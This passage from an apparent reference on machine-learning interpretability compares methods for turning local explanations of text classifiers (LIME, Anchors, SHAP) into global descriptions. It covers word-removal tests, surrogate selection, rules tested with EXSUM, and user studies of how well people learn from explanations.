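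The two comparisons probably disagree because they used different tests. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text, choosing the highest-ranked words it contained. A rare word at the top of the list does not hurt the list's result in this test, because texts without that word lose the next word on the list that they contain. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top-ranked words from the whole collection. Texts containing none of those words stayed unchanged, so removing a list of 20 rare words has almost no effect.

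Suppose that, in a collection of 10,000 reviews, removing "zestful" lowers the score of one review by 0.5, while removing "great" lowers the scores of 1,000 reviews by 0.1 each. The average fall over the collection is 0.00005 for "zestful" and 0.01 for "great". "Great" has the larger effect overall, although "zestful" has the larger effect where it occurs, so which list is right depends on how "globally important" is defined. The difference between LIME and Anchors may also have contributed to the disagreement between the lists.

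Cost is a further problem with adding up local explanations. Explaining 10,000 texts with 5,000 variants each takes 50 million queries. Mor and colleagues report that the released version of Anchors took almost two days for 10,000 documents, and more than an hour after they optimised the code. They then made several changes to find the top 20 words sooner:

1. The search starts with the texts that the classifier is most confident about, and keeps a provisional top 20 that a user can look at while it runs.
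2. For each word, it calculates the score the word would reach if all its remaining occurrences turned out to be anchors. If that isn't enough to enter the top 20, it skips the word.
3. It uses fewer samples to decide whether a word is an anchor, since an occasional mistake matters less in a total over many texts.
4. It ignores rare words and stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of".

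Together, these shortcuts made the search up to 30 times faster, usually with some loss of quality. About 80% of the top words stayed the same. Ignoring stop words is the most questionable shortcut, because it assumes that the classifier doesn't rely on them.

The best evidence that the lists describe the classifier comes from a test in which Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences around some of the top words and added them to texts of the opposite class. "Small" was a top word for toy reviews that weren't spam. Adding "It is just a small item" to the spam reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, while "It is just a usual item" lowered it by only 8%. Adding "That game's theme is love" to reviews that weren't spam lowered accuracy by 44%, compared with 6% when "animals" replaced "love". These texts played no part in finding the words, so the test could easily have failed. But the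 researchers chose only a few sentences, and the reviews had at most 200 characters, so an extra sentence was a large part of the text.

### Keeping a few surrogates

A list of words can't show that "unpredictable" counts in favor of a film but against a car. Two surrogates can, if one covers the film reviews and the other the car reviews. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) looks for such a set by generating hundreds of local surrogates and keeping the few that work best for the rest of the data.

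Their method measures the error of every surrogate on every item, including the items it wasn't made for. A set of surrogates S covers an item if at least one of them has an error of no more than ε there:

coverage(S) = share of items where the smallest error of any surrogate in S is ≤ ε

The search adds one surrogate at a time, choosing the one that increases coverage most. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size. Other versions reduce the average of the smallest errors instead, or balance the two goals.

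Seppäläinen and colleagues tried this on 12 datasets with several ways of generating surrogates, including LIME and SHAP. In many cases, five surrogates predicted the model's outputs on new items about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Many local explanations are therefore redundant, which gives some hope of learning about a whole model from a few of them.

High coverage alone doesn't show that the surrogates explain the classifier, because the method picks the best surrogate for each item after the model's output is known. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and one surrogate always answers "positive" while another always answers "negative". For any text, one of the two matches the classifier, so the pair has perfect coverage but explains nothing. The results on new items are better evidence, because the method chose each surrogate without using the model's output, taking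 the one assigned to the most similar item in the training data.

The datasets were also tables of numbers, with between 7 and 57 columns, so the result may not hold for text. A LIME surrogate for a 20-word sentence has weights for 20 words. If another review shares only "the" and "film" with that sentence, the surrogate has almost no information for predicting how the classifier will label that review, so five such surrogates could hardly cover a large collection of reviews. Surrogates of whole topics would be more likely to cover it, but they would need many more weights.

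### Grouping similar texts

Another compromise is to make a separate list of words for each kind of text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* for a classifier that decides whether a customer-service message came from a person or a chatbot. They group parts of messages by dialogue act, meaning what the writer is doing, such as stating the number of travellers.

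Before the system goes into use, it calculates local word weights for a large set of messages. It combines these weights separately for each pairing of dialogue act and class, and stores the top words and phrases for each pairing. When a new message arrives, the system identifies its dialogue acts, looks up their lists and adds the scores. The resulting list is broader than a local explanation but still relevant to the message. In one example, phrases such as "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot, while "my wife" pointed to a person.

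Yuan and colleagues compared these lists with a single global list, using the AOPC measure from Mor and colleagues and up to 20 words. The grouped lists did better for both datasets, both classes and both formulas tested, and the differences were statistically significant. Part of the advantage arises because a list made for messages about hotels contains more words from a hotel message than a list made for everything, so removing its words changes more of the message. This helps someone reading about one message, but it doesn't show that the classifier follows different rules for different dialogue acts.

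The groups also have to match the contexts that change a word's effect on the classifier's output. Grouping reviews by topic would separate the two uses of "unpredictable", but grouping by length would still average them together.

### Describing the whole classifier directly

A single surrogate can approximate the whole classifier without local explanations by learning from its outputs on thousands of real texts, as the trees and regressions in the first part of this reference do. On the Adult dataset in Seppäläinen and colleagues' study, a single linear model had a smaller average error on new items than even the full set of local surrogates. But it was within the error limit for only about 60% of the items, fewer than the local surrogates were.

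A simpler method is to calculate, for each word, the share of texts containing it that the classifier labels positive. This takes one query per text and no variants. Mor and colleagues used it as a baseline, and removing the words chosen by their own formula had a larger effect. The simpler method can't separate a word's effect from the effects of the words it appears with. If "popcorn" mostly occurs in reviews full of praise, it will look important even if the classifier ignores it. Deleting the word would show that it has no effect.

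Shakeel (2020), in *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, tests each word without any surrounding words. The method, called WordsWorth scores, runs the classifier on one word at a time, in every possible position of the input. Shakeel applied it to a neural network trained on IMDb reviews and compared the scores with LIME's weights, but describes the project as work in progress. With 10,000 words and 200 positions, the method would need two million queries, as many as LIME needs for 400 reviews.

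WordsWorth scores have a clear meaning, unlike some averages of local weights. But they come from scoring each word alone, and people rarely write one-word reviews. The scores also miss interactions between words. "Never" and "fails" might both get negative scores, and the list wouldn't show that "never fails" is a compliment.

### Testing a stated rule

People rarely use any of these formulas. They read a few explanations and form an impression, such as that the classifier relies on strongly positive words and ignores stop words. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, turn such impressions into rules that they can test. A rule specifies a kind of word and a range for its weight, and has three scores:

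- **Coverage** is the share of all words in the texts that the rule applies to.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose weights fall in the stated range.
- **Sharpness** is 1 minus the chance that the weight of a random word falls in the range. A rule with a very wide range is nearly always right but has low sharpness.

A RoBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT, identified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 95.6% accuracy. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" a weight of 0.48, on a scale where the largest weight in the test data was 1. A reader who inferred from this that even more positive words, such as "flawless" and "charming", have weights at least as large would usually be wrong. Such words make up 1.6% of all words, and only 3.1% of them have weights of at least 0.48.

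The reader correctly inferred the direction of the effect but overestimated its size. Only 3.1% of strongly positive words had weights of 0.48 or more, but that is about 15 times the rate for all words, which was 0.2%. To reach a validity of 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1. The widened rule means only that strongly positive words rarely count against a review, and a random word would satisfy it 71% of the time.

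The belief that stop words have negligible weights was also often wrong. A range of −0.05 to 0.05 had a validity of 64%, so more than a third of stop words had weights outside it.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated readers who had seen 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Some readers started with an expectation, for example that stop words have weights near zero, and adjusted it to what they saw. Others ignored their expectations and used the range that contained the middle 90% of the weights. A third group remembered a separate range for every word. The table shows the validity of their rules on 1,910 other sentences.

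| Rule | 1 random text | 10 random texts | 30 random texts | 30 texts from SP-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, from expectation | 63% | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Stop words, from expectation | 58% | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| Positive words, from observed range | 45% | 75% | 82% | 88% |
| Stop words, from observed range | 73% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Separate range for each word | 41% | 68% | 78% | 73% |

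Reading more explanations helped readers who relied on what they saw, but hardly helped those who started with an expectation, because the expectation was wrong and they kept giving it weight. Choosing the texts with SP-LIME didn't help much either. It raised the validity for positive words to 88%, but with a much wider range, and it did worse on stop words. SP-LIME favours texts with new words, so common words get less attention than they would in a random sample.

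High validity means little if a rule isn't also sharp. After 30 random texts, the observed range for stop words was right 86% of the time, but it was wide enough to include 76% of all words. Treating each word separately produced over 500 rules, often with very different ranges for similar words, and these rules still covered only about half of the words in new sentences.

With 300 sentences and about three hours of work, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules that covered every word. The rules' validity on new sentences was 89.4%, whereas ranges of the same width would contain a random word's weight about 74% of the time. The rules did better than most of the simulated readers, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the description of the classifier is still rough.

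Writing the rules did reveal two patterns that a few explanations might not. Negation words such as "not" nearly always had negative weights, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. Stop words tended to have slightly positive weights, apparently because the classifier gave lower scores to the ungrammatical variants that SHAP made by masking them. The weight of "the" may therefore reflect how the classifier scores ungrammatical sentences, as critics of deletion would expect.

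Rules can also take context into account. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues used LIME to explain a BERT classifier that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. One of their rules predicts a word's weight from the weight of the same word in the other question. Eleven rules of this kind covered every word, with a validity of 90.0% on new pairs. Giving each word a range around its own average weight took more than 2,000 rules, which covered 82.3% of words with a validity of 84.4% at about the same sharpness. This is direct evidence against averaging weights word by word, at least for a task where so much depends on the other question.

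All of these scores measure whether a rule describes the explanations correctly. If the explanations misrepresent the classifier, a rule can have a validity of 100% and still be wrong about the classifier. To check whether a rule holds for the classifier, one has to test it on the classifier's outputs, as Mor and colleagues did by adding sentences to reviews.

### What people learn from explanations

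In Cesarini and colleagues' study, people preferred global explanations, although local ones did more to speed up their responses. Participants saw local rules from Anchors and global rules from a decision tree, in addition to the word lists described earlier. Anchors shortened response times the most, while lists of word weights generally slowed people down.

The rules followed the same pattern as the word lists: average satisfaction was 2.96 out of 5 for the tree and 2.62 for Anchors. The researchers suggest that global explanations contain familiar words that suit any film review, while local ones often contain rarer words that look odd. But an odd word may be what the classifier responded to.

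Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used a task closer to understanding the classifier. Online workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the label that a neural network had given it, even if that label was wrong. The 445 workers for film reviews and 406 for newsgroup messages about Christianity or atheism made 15,300 guesses in the main experiment. The table shows how often their guesses matched the network's label.

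| How the highlighted words were chosen | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME with 500 variants | 80% | 74% |
| LIME with 5,000 variants | 85% | 76% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 87% | 74% |
| Gradients | 85% | 79% |

The most informative cases are the classifier's mistakes, because a worker who judges only the review will guess the classifier's answer wrong. When the network had labelled a positive film review negative, workers guessed its answer correctly 36% of the time with 10 random words highlighted, and 78% of the time with words chosen by deletion. Workers therefore learned something about the classifier from the explanations that they couldn't get from the text.

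The workers may not have learned much about the whole classifier from the explanations, though. The highlighted words were the strongest evidence for the label the network had chosen, so a worker could often succeed by reading only those words and judging whether they sounded positive. The workers never had to predict the label of a different review, as someone who had drawn a conclusion about the whole classifier would need to do.

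Nguyen also compared the guesses with automatic tests that delete the highlighted words. The correlation between AOPC and the workers' accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on film reviews, depending on whether the network was right and which label it gave, and from −0.16 to 0.34 on newsgroup messages. A higher AOPC is therefore weak evidence that people will find an explanation useful, and the same applies to the comparisons of global lists.

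Yuan and colleagues asked thirteen people which explanation they preferred. Each person compared four of the new reports with lists of local word weights, and participants chose the new report in 69% of cases. The new reports also included plain-English explanations and a word cloud, so we can't tell from the survey whether grouping the weights by dialogue act affected their preference.

Some of the failures in Nguyen's study show why a local explanation may need global information to make sense. For one film review that the network wrongly labelled positive, the highlighted words included "quentin", "clint" and "unhappy". The network had learned from its training reviews to associate the two names with praise, but most workers didn't know this and guessed "negative". In another case, the highlighted words in a message plainly from the atheism group were "thank", "mail" and "seminary". These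 words were more common in the Christianity group, and the network confidently chose that label, but workers guessed "atheism". Nguyen suggests showing how often each highlighted word occurs in each class.
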